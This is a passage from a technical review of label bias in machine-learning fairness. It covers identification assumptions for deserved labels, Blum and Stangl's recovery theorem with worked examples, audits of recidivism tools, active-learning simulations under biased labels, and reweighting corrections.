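Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, work out a set of assumptions that is sufficient. Their target label is the "desert decision", the decision a person deserves. With two groups and two kinds of record there are four kinds of person, so the data supply four numbers, namely the share of each kind that received a positive label. There are twelve unknowns: for each kind, the share who deserve a positive label, the rate of wrong rejection and the rate of wrong approval. Three assumptions reduce the twelve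 to four:

- People with the same record are equally deserving, whichever group they belong to.
- Annotators never approve an undeserving person in B or reject a deserving one in A.
- The record helps to predict who is deserving but does not affect the rate of wrong rejection in B, written α, or of wrong approval in A, written β.

If τ is the deserving share for a given record, annotators approve τ(1 − α) of the people in B with that record and τ + (1 − τ)β of those in A. These four equations have a single solution. Writing b₁ and b₀ for the approval rates of strong and weak records in B, and a₁ and a₀ for those in A, the deserving share for strong records is

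τ₁ = b₁(a₁ − a₀) / [b₁(1 − a₀) − b₀(1 − a₁)]

and the share for weak records has b₀ in place of the first b₁. For example, if annotators approve 82% and 28% in A and 48% and 12% in B, the formula multiplies both of B's rates by 5/3. The deserving shares are then 80% and 20%, which implies that α is 40% and β is 10%.

The result depends mostly on the assumption of equal merit, which rules out an accurate annotator from the start. If the groups really differed and annotators judged everyone correctly, the same approval rates could arise, and the formula would wrongly indicate discrimination. The assumptions have some testable consequences. For example, approval must be at least as common in A as in B for each kind of record, and a strong record must change approval in the same direction in both groups. Zhang and colleagues point out that data violating these conditions refute the assumptions,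 but the assumptions may still be false if the data satisfy them.

The assumption of equal merit is easier to defend in the experiment to which they apply the method, because its researchers assigned Black-sounding and white-sounding names to fictitious résumés at random.

### Blum and Stangl's theorem

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether an ordinary fairness constraint could correct the bias without anyone estimating its size. They prove that equal opportunity can do so under these assumptions:

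- Group B makes up a share r of the population. The model can see each person's group and can use a different rule for each.
- The most accurate possible rule accepts the same share p of each group. It is wrong about each person with the same probability η, whatever the person's group or features, so the two groups are equally qualified overall.
- The labels in A are correct. In B, each qualified person's label becomes negative with probability ν, again whatever the person's features. Unqualified people in B never receive a positive label.
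- Some people in B may be missing from the data. A qualified person remains with probability β₊ and an unqualified one with probability β₋.
- There is unlimited data.

A developer then looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels, among all rules that satisfy equal opportunity on those labels. Blum and Stangl prove that this search finds the most accurate rule if two inequalities hold:

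(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If the upper inequality fails, the search rejects everyone. If the lower one fails, it accepts everyone. When nobody is missing from the data, the lower inequality always holds and the upper one becomes

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

The part before the plus sign measures how strongly the correct labels in A favour accepting the people whom the best rule accepts. The part after it measures the same thing in B, and is negative if most such people there have negative labels. The condition therefore requires A's correct labels to outweigh B's distorted ones. If B is no more than a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the condition holds for every flip rate below 100%.

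### A worked example

Suppose group B has the biased annotator above and makes up 30% of the population. Group A has the same mix of strong and weak records and the same shares of qualified people, but its labels are correct. The best rule accepts everyone with a strong record and is wrong about 20% of people, so p = 0.5, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.4. The table compares four rules. The last column shows how many people with a positive recorded label each rule accepts, the figure that equal opportunity compares across groups.

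| Rule | Errors on recorded labels | Errors on target labels | Accepted among recorded positives (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong records in both groups | 23.6% | 20% | 80% / 80% |
| Accept strong records in A, reject all of B | 23.0% | 29% | 80% / 0% |
| Reject everyone | 44% | 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Accept everyone | 56% | 50% | 100% / 100% |

Training without a constraint rejects all of B, because only 48% of the labels for strong records there are positive. This makes slightly fewer errors than the best rule on the recorded labels, but many more on the target labels. Equal opportunity excludes that outcome because it accepts 80% of recorded positives in A and none in B. Rejecting everyone would satisfy the constraint, but it would also reject well-qualified people in A, whose labels are correct. That would raise the recorded error to 44%, so training with the constraint selects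 the best rule instead. The left side of the inequality is 0.42 − 0.012 = 0.408, well above zero.

The constraint makes a difference only if the bias is severe enough. At a flip rate below 37.5%, most labels for strong records in B would still be positive, and ordinary training would find the best rule without the constraint.

The theorem assumes from the start that the groups are equally qualified, so it cannot settle which of the two worlds is the real one. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) observes that the most accurate rule in Blum and Stangl's model is perfectly fair by construction. Using the constraint therefore carries a risk if the groups are not equally qualified. In the worked example that risk is worth taking, because the constraint lowers error by 9 percentage points if the annotator is biased and raises it by only 0.6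 points if the annotator is right.

The constraint is a worse bet when the flip rate is 90%. It would still save 9 points if the bias were real, but would lose 12.6 points if it were not. A developer would then want independent evidence that the groups are equally qualified. Blum and Stangl mention that such evidence exists for some crimes, which different groups commit about equally often but for which police arrest one group far more.

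### Why other constraints do worse

Equal opportunity uses only the people with positive recorded labels. In this model, everyone in B with a positive label really is qualified, because the annotator never approves an unqualified person there. They are also a random sample of the qualified people in B, because the flips don't depend on features. Any rule therefore has the same acceptance rate among recorded positives as among truly qualified people.

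Equalized odds also uses the negative labels, and B's negatives include the qualified people whom the annotator rejected. In the example, the best rule accepts 20% of the recorded negatives in A and 37% of those in B. Equalized odds requires these rates to be equal, so it excludes the best rule.

Researchers disagree about demographic parity. Blum and Stangl call it inadequate, but their concrete counterexample involves people missing from the data. If half the qualified people in B are missing, a perfect rule accepts a third of B's remaining members and half of A's, so it violates the constraint. Flipped labels don't have this effect because demographic parity doesn't use labels. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove that a rule trained on flipped labels to satisfy demographic parity still satisfies it on unbiased data. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far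 Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give conditions under which demographic parity recovers the most accurate rule, and the worked example meets those conditions.

Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting, which gives positive labels in B more weight so that the ratio of total positive to total negative weight matches A's. In the example the weight is 7/3, and strong records in B then have more positive weight than negative. But reweighting can fail if some labels are flipped and some people are also missing from the data. Suppose the best rule is never wrong, a quarter of each group is qualified, the annotator rejects half of the qualified people in B, and two thirds of the unqualified people in B are missing. A quarter of B's remaining labels are positive, just as in A, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the qualified people in B have negative labels.

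| Method | Qualified people missing from B | Labels flipped at random in B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Can recover the best rule | Can recover | Can recover |
| Equalized odds | Can recover | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Can recover | Can recover | May fail |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Can recover | Fails in general |

Equal opportunity has this advantage only if the annotator's mistakes are wrong rejections in B. If the annotator instead judges B correctly but approves some unqualified people in A, then A's negative labels are all correct but some of its positive labels are wrong, so a developer should compare rates of wrong approval. An annotator who makes both mistakes, like the one who wrongly approved 10 people in A and wrongly rejected 10 in B, distorts both comparisons, and only demographic parity is unaffected by the flipped labels. Liao and Naghizadeh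 likewise find that different constraints withstand different errors, so a developer needs to know what kind of mistake the annotators make before choosing a constraint.

Their analysis also shows that a constraint can give a firm more reason to improve its labels. Without one, biased labels in B change the firm's decisions about B but not about A, so a firm with few applicants from B has little reason to pay for better labels. A constraint ties the two groups' decisions together, so errors in B's labels affect the firm's decisions about everyone.

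### When the errors are not random

The recovery result depends heavily on the assumption that flips are unrelated to a person's features. Suppose the annotator rejects half of the qualified people in B who have strong records and none of those with weak records. The labels are still positive for 30% of the group, so the overall rate doesn't reveal the change. But the best rule now accepts only 67% of the recorded positives in B, compared with 80% in A, so the equal opportunity constraint excludes it.

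The resulting rule depends on how finely the model can divide people. If the model can only distinguish strong records from weak ones, and must treat people in the same group with the same kind of record alike, only accepting everyone or rejecting everyone satisfies the constraint. Rejecting everyone makes fewer errors on the recorded labels. If the model can also reject some people with strong records at random, the rule that meets the constraint with the fewest such errors accepts everyone with a strong record in B but only five sixths of those in A. This rule satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels, but on the target labels it accepts 80% of qualified people in B and 67% in A, a new unfairness produced by the constraint.

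In the example with 50 qualified people per group, the copying model was a more extreme case because it could predict exactly which qualified people the annotator would reject.

*How to be fair?* shows what random flips leave intact. If an annotator's error rates depend only on a person's group and target label, then

P(recorded label positive) = (1 − f − u) × P(target label positive) + u

for people in one group with given features, where f is the rate of wrong rejection and u the rate of wrong approval. In the worked example f = 0.4 and u = 0, so the annotator turns 80% into 48% and 20% into 12%. Provided that f + u is below 1, the relationship is a rising straight line. Sharma and Deshpande draw the useful consequence that the bias does not change the order of people within a group. A model trained on the biased labels still ranks strong records in B above weak ones, and only its cut-off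 is wrong. Errors that depend on features can destroy even the ranking. If the annotator rejected 80% of qualified people with strong records and nobody qualified with a weak one, the labels would be positive for 16% of strong records and 20% of weak ones.

According to *How to be fair?*, a developer who knows the form of the bias must still decide what would be equal without it before choosing a remedy. Either the groups would have the same overall rate of positive labels, or only people with the same features would have the same chance of a positive label. In some of the cases the paper analyses, minimising the usual measure of unfairness does not lead to the fairest result.

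### How far the theorem extends

Sharma and Deshpande relax several of Blum and Stangl's assumptions. They first prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in the original model. They then let the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit δ < 1/2. If the groups are still equally qualified, the same inequalities, with δ in place of η, guarantee recovery.

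Another extension covers any distribution of people but lets the ideal rule decline to judge difficult cases. The rule accepts people whose chance of being qualified is at least 1 − δ, rejects those whose chance is δ or less, and abstains on the rest. If it satisfies equal opportunity for the people it judges, a model trained on biased labels with that constraint makes the same decisions about them. The result offers no guarantee about the difficult cases, where a model's help might be most useful.

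Their most general result applies to any set of rules a developer might choose from, including simple ones that cannot set a separate cut-off for each group. It requires the best rule in the set to satisfy equal opportunity and to be robust, meaning that it remains the best after small distortions, of size up to ε, in people's chances of being qualified. When labels are flipped but nobody is missing, their condition simplifies to rν ≤ ε. In the worked example rν is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the best rule must remain the best after distortions of 12%. It does if the developer can choose any rule at all, because the worst such distortion would lower the chance for a strong record from 80% to about 53%, which is still above half.

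Sharma and Deshpande also consider bias that accumulates, as it might if each year's labels depended on the previous year's biased decisions. Several rounds of bias have the same effect as one round with a higher flip rate. If an annotator rejects 40% of the remaining positives in B on each of three rounds, the combined flip rate is 78%. Given unlimited data, the worked example would still pass the test at that rate.

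These extensions make the original theorem less fragile, but none of them covers an annotator who is more prejudiced against some qualified people in B than against others.

### Hiding the group from the model

So far the model has known each person's group. If the same rule suits both groups, as in the worked example, hiding the group would be enough. The model would then pool all the strong records, of which 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 48% = 70% have positive labels, and would accept everyone with a strong record. Blum and Stangl note that a developer in this position could also learn the rule from A's correct labels and ignore B's. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) supports this idea with an experiment. It flipped positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group and found that even weak label bias could make it better to leave that group out of the training data. But if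 the groups need different rules, a developer can't learn B's rule from A's labels.

It is also hard to hide the group when a model has detailed information about people. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove that a model inherits label bias in proportion to how well its features reveal the group. They measure a model's bias by altering the gender cues in an application, such as names and pronouns, and comparing the scores of the male and female versions. If the error in the labels depends only on gender, then

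bias of the model = bias it would have with correct labels + (average bonus for men − average bonus for women) × D

where D is how much altering the cues changes the probability that the applicant is a man, judged from the model's features.

Isley and colleagues tested the formula on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then added points for men and subtracted points for women. The model's inputs did not include gender, but they did include embeddings (numerical summaries) of each applicant's essays, letters and other documents. D was 0.91, so the model reproduced almost all of the added bias. If men gained an average of 2.5 points and women lost the same, the model would reproduce about 4.6 points of the added 5-point gap, on a scale where most applicants scored between 10 and 17. With that much bias, almost no women remained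 in the top fifth of applicants.

Even with the original scores, the model scored male versions of an application 0.67 points lower than female versions. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant information correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. A model that received more of the relevant information showed almost no bias. Unequal treatment by a model therefore doesn't prove that its labels were biased, and fixing the labels may not make the treatment equal.

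### How little label bias can overturn an audit

A developer who cannot recover the target labels can still ask how much label bias would change a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this in their 2020 study of tools that predict reoffending. They call people who reoffend without being rearrested "hidden recidivists". For simplicity, they assume that police never arrest an innocent person and that all hidden recidivists are white, so in effect they count only the extra ones among white people.

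They applied this method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives American defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. It appeared to be calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested about equally often (p = 0.49 in a test for a difference). Twenty hidden recidivists among the white defendants would make the tool fail that test if all 20 had a score of 8. If no more than 10% of white reoffenders could be hidden at any one score, 30 would be enough. In a different test of calibration, the tool might fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, and would fail at about 7% whatever their scores.

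Label bias can also make a model appear unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a similar tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. The tool could pass the calibration test as a predictor of reoffending if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being rearrested. Those 1,001 people would make up 6.9% of all white reoffenders.

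These figures show what is possible rather than what is likely, because they assume the hidden recidivists are wherever they would change the result most. The data can't rule this out. Suppose police rearrest 40 of 100 white defendants, and the tool had rated 20 of those 40 as low risk, a miss rate of 50%. If 10 others reoffended undetected, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 40%, if the tool had rated all 10 as high risk, to 60%, if it had rated all 10 as low risk.

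Such gaps are more plausible for some crimes than for others. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal policing affects those arrests much less. An auditor could use such evidence to narrow the range of possible results. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) offers a computational method for doing this. The method reproduces Fogliato and colleagues' bounds and lets the auditor vary the assumptions behind them. The paper warns that unrealistic assumptions can make a conclusion look far more secure than it is.

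## Simulations of active learning with biased labels

Blum and Stangl's theorem assumes unlimited data, but developers use active learning when they can afford only a few hundred labels. To study that case, researchers hide a dataset's labels and reveal each one only when the algorithm selects that example. Most of these simulations assume the revealed labels are correct, so they provide a baseline for how the choice of examples affects fairness when nobody mislabels anything.

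### Choosing examples to make a model fairer

The Fair Active Learning algorithm of Anahideh and colleagues gives each unlabelled example the score

score(x) = α H(x) + (1 − α) [F_now − E(F_after)]

where H(x) is the entropy, F_now is the current model's unfairness and E(F_after) is its expected unfairness once someone has labelled x. The developer picks α, between 0 and 1, to balance accuracy against fairness. The awkward part is E(F_after), because nobody has labelled x yet. The algorithm retrains the model once for each possible answer, measures the unfairness of each retrained model, and weights the results by the current model's probabilities:

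E(F_after) = Σ P(y | x) F(model retrained with x labelled y)

Suppose that, early in training, a loan model approves 50% of men and 30% of women. Labelling one woman would narrow the 20-point gap to 14 points if she is creditworthy and widen it to 22 if she isn't. If the model estimates a 70% chance that she is creditworthy, the expected gap is 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 22 = 16.4 points, a reduction of 3.6. But if earlier biased labels have lowered that estimate to 30%, the expected reduction is only 0.4 points, and the algorithm will probably select someone else to be labelled.

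Label bias can affect which examples the algorithm chooses even when the fairness measure, such as demographic parity, uses no labels. With equalized odds, the algorithm also needs labels to measure unfairness, so the developer must first label a random subset of people.

In their 2021 experiments, Anahideh and colleagues used 5,875 American criminal records and Adult, a standard dataset of 45,222 people from the 1994 US census, labeled by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. They started with six labels, stopped at 200, and repeated the process on 30 random splits of the data. With α at 0.6, the model's predictions depended much less on race or sex than after ordinary uncertainty sampling, and accuracy was similar. The accuracy result relies on correct labels, but the fairness result doesn't, because its main measure was demographic parity.

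Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, take a simpler approach, known as adaptive sampling. Their algorithm measures the model's loss (a score for how wrong its predictions are) separately for each group on a fixed comparison set. It draws the next labelled example from the group with the highest loss, updates the model and measures again. The goal is to make the loss of the worst-served group as low as possible. For loss functions with a convenient bowl shape, they prove that after T updates the expected loss of that group is at most

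lowest achievable value + WL/√T + 2R

W and L are constants that describe the range of possible models and the steepness of the loss. Four times as many updates halve the middle term. R limits how far the losses on the comparison set can be from those in the whole population, but it only accounts for random error from a small sample. If the comparison set has the same label bias as the training examples, the guarantee applies to the recorded labels, not the target ones. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes accurate labels and that a classifier may otherwise reproduce the biases in the data.

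In a variant, the algorithm sometimes samples from the whole population instead of the worst-served group. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) found that some of this broader sampling is necessary, because an algorithm that always samples from the worst-served group can settle on the wrong mix of groups.

### Uncertainty sampling with correct labels

An algorithm that requests labels for uncertain cases might gather more information about groups for which the model predicts poorly, even without a fairness term. *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?* (Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian et al., 2021) tested this with a scoring rule called BALD. The rule compares predictions from several versions of the same model and favours examples on which they differ. If every version gives an answer a 50% chance, the score is 0, because the example is probably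 ambiguous. If half the versions give it a 100% chance and the other half give it 0%, the score is 1 bit.

The task was to tell images of the letter "a" from images of "d", with red and blue letters as the two groups. In one dataset, each letter was mostly in its own colour, and in the other, one colour was rare. A computer generated the images, so every label was correct.

| After labelling 10% of the images | Accuracy gap, random choice | Accuracy gap, BALD | Overall accuracy, random choice | Overall accuracy, BALD |
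|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to letter | 10.7 points | 3.6 points | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| One colour rare | 4.7 points | 2.1 points | 88.5% | 94.1% |

BALD did better on both measures, although these are averages of only three runs. Choosing equal numbers of red and blue letters hardly helped in the first dataset, where the gap remained 10.3 points, because most of the red letters could still be the same letter. BALD probably helped by finding the exceptions.

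Three years later, *ReSGrAL* (van Liebergen, Schaaphok and Sileno, 2024) reported less encouraging results on the Adult dataset. Uncertainty sampling could increase the demographic parity gap between men and women faster than it improved accuracy, and in some cases the model's gap exceeded the one in the dataset. The paper's remedy, also called ReSGrAL, applies uncertainty sampling separately within each of 13 occupational groups. It kept accuracy about the same and produced a smaller gap.

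The choice of fairness measure explains part of the disagreement. A perfect model of the letters has no accuracy gap, so learning the task better tends to reduce unfairness. In Adult, about a third of men and a tenth of women have the favourable label, so a perfect model of the recorded labels has a parity gap of roughly 20 points. An untrained model can only become accurate by moving towards that gap. This doesn't explain why some models overshot it. They may have done so because a model that always picks the likelier answer can exaggerate a difference, as the network trained to judge faces did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. The scoring rules also differed, since ordinary uncertainty sampling keeps selecting ambiguous people to be labelled and BALD does not. The two studies changed too many things at once to separate these causes.

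A newer experiment shows how much the results depend on the measure of unfairness. In *FairBED*, Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026) ran both random and entropy-based selection on census income data. They recorded the parity gap and the average change in a model's prediction for the same person when they changed only the recorded sex.

| After 400 labels, average of 24 runs | Random choice | Highest entropy |
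|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| Parity gap | 24.4 points | 18.1 points |
| Effect of changing the recorded sex | 5.9 points | 8.6 points |

Entropy-based selection made the model fairer by the first measure and less fair by the second. Hedman and colleagues also found that it narrowed the parity gap, whereas van Liebergen and colleagues had seen the gap widen. However, Hedman and colleagues compared average probabilities rather than final decisions, and half the people in their data had high incomes.

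Uncertainty can direct queries to the wrong group even when every label is correct. In *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline a small structure in synthetic brain scans. When the algorithm averaged entropy, a measure of uncertainty, over the entire scan, it selected more scans from the group that the model already served well. Measuring entropy only around the structure and giving more weight to the worse-served group cut the final disparity by 75% (from 0.069 to 0.018) in the dataset with the larger difference between groups. However, that weight depends on the model's performance on the labelled examples, so biased labels could cause the algorithm to favour the wrong group.

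Results for text have been just as uneven. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) tested whether the algorithm would find subgroups that were missing from the initial training data. On news articles, the model found 90% of the relevant texts in the missing subgroups with uncertainty sampling, compared with 56% with random choice. On hate speech, it found 2% with uncertainty sampling and 17% with random choice.

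In some studies, the benefit attributed to uncertainty sampling may come simply from using fewer examples. In *‘Choose your Data Wisely’*, Chandra, Ganguly and colleagues (2023) selected subsets of data that already had labels. On criminal records, their measure of unequal false-negative rates fell from 0.165 with the full dataset to 0.141 with uncertainty sampling and 0.143 with random selection. On photographs of faces, uncertainty sampling did have a clear advantage (0.246 against 0.406).

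### Comparing recorded and target labels

In 2022, Li and colleagues checked their models against a second set of labels, which these studies lack. They compared random sampling, uncertainty sampling, Fair Active Learning, adaptive sampling, and a hybrid that chooses a group as adaptive sampling does and then requests a label for the member the model is least certain about. The algorithms were given only the recorded labels, but Li and colleagues evaluated each model against both the recorded and the target labels. They averaged the results over ten random splits, with 70% of the data used for training.

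Their first dataset was Adult, where recorded income stood in for a quality such as skill. To simulate the target label, they changed the labels of randomly chosen low-income women to favourable until women had the same share of favourable labels as men. By the rounded figures above, this means relabelling about a quarter of low-income women. About 70% of the women with a favourable target label therefore had an unfavourable recorded one. Training began with five men and five women, and the algorithms chose the rest one at a time, up to a limit of 200 labels.

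The second dataset had 1,471 tweets, each with about ten labels from a pool of 170 online workers. The target labels came from an older collection whose workers had instructions to consider context and not just particular words. For each tweet, Li and colleagues recorded the label from the available worker with the greatest bias against African American English. The algorithms started with ten tweets and added ten at a time for 60 rounds.

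On Adult, Fair Active Learning appeared to work when the model was evaluated against the recorded labels. The model seemed more accurate for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as labels accumulated. Against the target labels, the model was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. The equal-opportunity results were similar. The measured gap favoured women at first and vanished after about 80 labels, so a developer might have stopped there and declared success, even though the true gap disadvantaged women from the start and kept growing.

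The tweets showed the same pattern under uncertainty sampling. The model appeared more accurate on African American English when judged against the recorded labels, though this gap shrank towards zero, but it was increasingly more accurate on other tweets when judged against the target labels. These results were among the starkest, but Li and colleagues report similar ones for the other strategies. When they compared accuracy gaps across all five strategies, uncertainty sampling looked fairest on the recorded labels in both datasets and least fair on the target labels.

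### Why a shrinking gap can hide a growing one

These reversals don't necessarily mean that the extra data made the model worse for women. In the Adult simulation, men's recorded and target labels are identical. For example, a model could reject every woman throughout training while its accuracy for men rises from 75% to 80%.

| | Fewer labels | More labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for men, by either set of labels | 75% | 80% |
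| Accuracy for women, recorded labels | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy for women, target labels | 67% | 67% |
| Measured gap | 15 points in women's favour | 10 points in women's favour |
| True gap | 8 points against women | 13 points against women |

The measured gap shrinks and the true gap grows, even though the model treats women the same as before. The two gaps add up to 23 points here, so reducing one enlarges the other. More generally, their sum is 23 × (1 − 2a), where a is the share of the relabelled women whom the model accepts. If a is small and similar for all strategies, the strategy with the smallest measured gap must have the largest true gap. Uncertainty sampling might have ranked last on the target labels only because it learned to classify men best.

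Li and colleagues' main charts show the gaps but not each group's accuracy, so readers can't tell from them whether women became worse off or men better off. A widening gap is a problem either way for a developer who wants equal treatment, but it doesn't by itself show that collecting data harms the disadvantaged group.

The simulated target also creates a gap that better labels could not close. Li and colleagues chose the relabelled women at random, so nothing in those women's records distinguishes them from other low earners. Suppose a model accepts 60% of high-earning men, 60% of high-earning women and 10% of relabelled women. It satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels, but relabelled women make up 70% of the women who deserve acceptance under the target labels. The model therefore accepts 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25% of deserving women, compared with 60% of deserving men, a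 gap of 35 points.

Correct labels would close only part of that gap. A woman with probability p of a high income has probability p + 0.26(1 − p) of a favourable target label, which exceeds one half when p is above about 0.32. The most accurate model trained on target labels would therefore accept somewhat more women than one trained on income, but would still reject most of the relabelled women. Isolating the effect of label bias would require running the same strategies with target labels for training and comparing the results.

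### How biased labels steer the next query

A mistaken measurement does more damage in active learning than in an ordinary audit because it affects which labels the algorithm requests next. For example, when adaptive sampling uses accuracy as its measure on the Adult dataset, the recorded labels make women look well served, so the algorithm mostly requests labels for men. Its accuracy for men improves and the measured gap narrows, so the strategy seems to be working. Men's incomes are also harder to predict, because a third of men have high incomes and only a tenth of women do. The algorithm may therefore keep requesting labels for men until the labeling budget runs out.

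If the algorithm did ask for more women's labels, they would come from the same biased source. Among 50 more women, about 17 would merit a favourable label, but only about 5 would receive one. Training on the wrong labels for the other 12 would make the model more confident in rejecting similar women. Asking about men could be the better choice if one rule suits both groups, because men's labels are correct in this simulation. Finding the disadvantaged group is of little use unless the developer can also get better labels for it.

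Uncertainty sampling can concentrate on biased labels without measuring fairness at all. In the worked example used above for Blum and Stangl's theorem, the annotator rejects 40% of qualified people in group B, and the recorded labels have these entropies:

| | Share labelled qualified | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong record | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| Group A, weak record | 20% | 0.72 bits |
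| Group B, strong record | 48% | 1.00 bits |
| Group B, weak record | 12% | 0.53 bits |

Predictions for people in B with strong records are the most uncertain, and they remain so however many labels are collected, because the annotator's bias has moved them close to 50%. Random sampling would use about 30 of 200 labels on these people, who make up 15% of the population. Uncertainty sampling would use nearly all 200 on them, and the extra labels would only make the model more likely to reject them. BALD would stop prioritizing them sooner, since all versions of the model would come to agree on 48%, but that figure would still be wrong.

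### How far the 2022 results apply

Li and colleagues present the Adult simulation as a simplified illustration, not as an estimate of anyone's skill. The tweet labels come from real annotators, but the design makes them almost certain to conflict with the target labels, because Li and colleagues chose each annotator for disagreeing with those targets more often on one dialect. They then used the same target labels to judge the model. Each worker labelled only about 87 tweets on average, too few to measure individual bias precisely, so some who looked most biased may just have had an unlucky set of tweets. A developer who collected several labels per tweet and took the majority would probably see a smaller effect, unless most of the annotators shared the bias.

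Paid annotators also produced the reference labels, which come from one of the collections in which Sap and colleagues found African American English linked to the label "offensive". Li and colleagues accept that these labels may be biased and suggest that this would make their estimate of the problem too low. The comparison would indeed miss any harmless tweets that both sets of annotators wrongly labelled offensive. The choice of annotators therefore raises the estimate while the imperfect reference labels lower it, and nobody can tell from these data which effect is larger.

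The tweet experiment also doesn't closely resemble labelling on a tight budget. By the final round, the algorithms had used 610 of roughly 1,030 training tweets, so the strategies must have used many of the same tweets.

Li and colleagues used fairness-aware strategies that aim to equalise true positive rates on Adult and false positive rates on the tweets, both of which depend on the recorded labels. Another gap in the design is that they did not test a strategy that aims for demographic parity. Such a strategy would have detected that the model gave favourable predictions to fewer women, although it could not have determined whether more women deserved them.

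### Later simulations and strategies

Later work addresses parts of this problem but doesn't repeat the comparison of recorded and target labels. *Falcon* (2024) is a fair active learning algorithm that can pursue demographic parity by discarding unhelpful answers. For example, it may request a woman's label but add her to the training data only if the label is positive. If annotators wrongly reject qualified women but never approve unqualified ones, this rule happens to remove every wrong label, but it also removes the correct rejections. In the worked example, it would keep only positive labels for both strong and weak records in B, so a model could learn to accept nearly everyone in the group.

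Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested whether uncertainty sampling suffers because the cases it selects are also the hardest to label. On three datasets with correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of average accuracy. Uy then added errors at rates of up to 30%, either at random or more often in difficult cases. On breast cancer data, at most of the rates tested, errors in difficult cases reduced the advantage by about 1 point more than random errors did. The other two datasets showed no such effect, and on average uncertainty sampling never did worse than random sampling. However, none of the errors depended on group membership, and Uy did not measure fairness. The results suggest that uncertainty sampling can tolerate a fair amount of ordinary error, so any harm from biased labels is more likely to arise because their errors are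 one-sided.

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates loan decisions in which prejudice does depend on the group. The prejudiced scenarios raised the privileged group's qualification scores by 40% to 60% and lowered the other group's by the same percentage before loans were decided. The models received the data in one batch or in a stream and did not choose what to label. Training with a demographic parity constraint ranked first for fairness in all 16 batch scenarios and 15 of the 16 streaming ones. The fairness score included demographic parity itself, which makes this result less impressive.

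*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) estimates each annotator's accuracy and assigns cases accordingly, but it leaves a formal treatment of fairness in those assignments to future work. An overall accuracy figure also would not show whether an annotator is reliable about one group but prejudiced against another.

FairBED, by Hedman and colleagues, comes closer to the problem of prejudice because it starts from the idea that even genuine observations can record an unfair world. Its algorithm looks for examples that help to predict the outcome, and one version penalises examples that teach the model to treat otherwise identical people differently because of their group. An annotator who rejects qualified people only in group B creates that kind of difference in the labels, so the penalty might make the algorithm select fewer of the most biased labels. On the census data, this version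 reduced the effect of changing a person's recorded sex by up to 26% compared with random selection at the same accuracy. With a stronger penalty, accuracy fell from about 84% to 74%. Hedman and colleagues measured accuracy against recorded income, so this drop could overstate the loss if the recorded labels were biased and the model had avoided learning some of their errors.

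## Methods that correct biased labels

A developer who already has biased labels can try to correct them before or during training. The labels alone don't show how much correction they need, because a prejudiced annotator and an accurate one can produce the same labels. Every method therefore relies on outside information, such as the share of each group that deserves the favourable outcome or the rate at which annotators make each kind of mistake.

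### Reweighting until the groups match

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, treat the biased annotator as someone who tries to be accurate but falls short for some groups. They assume that the target labels satisfy a fairness constraint the developer can name, such as demographic parity. They also assume that the recorded labels are as close to the target labels as they can be, given how far they violate that constraint. If both assumptions hold and the constraint is demographic parity, the two sets of labels have a simple relationship within each group:

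odds of a positive target label = e^λ × odds of a positive recorded label

The odds are the probability of a positive label divided by the probability of a negative one, and λ is a single number for the whole group. The algorithm finds λ by trial:

1. Train a model with equal weights on all labels.
2. Compare the group's rate of positive predictions with the rate in the whole population.
3. Raise λ if the group's rate is too low and lower it if the rate is too high.
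4. Weight each positive label in the group by e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and each negative label by 1/(1 + e^λ), retrain the model, and go back to the second step.

The labels themselves never change. Jiang and Nachum consider this an advantage, because training on altered labels might legally count as training on falsified data.

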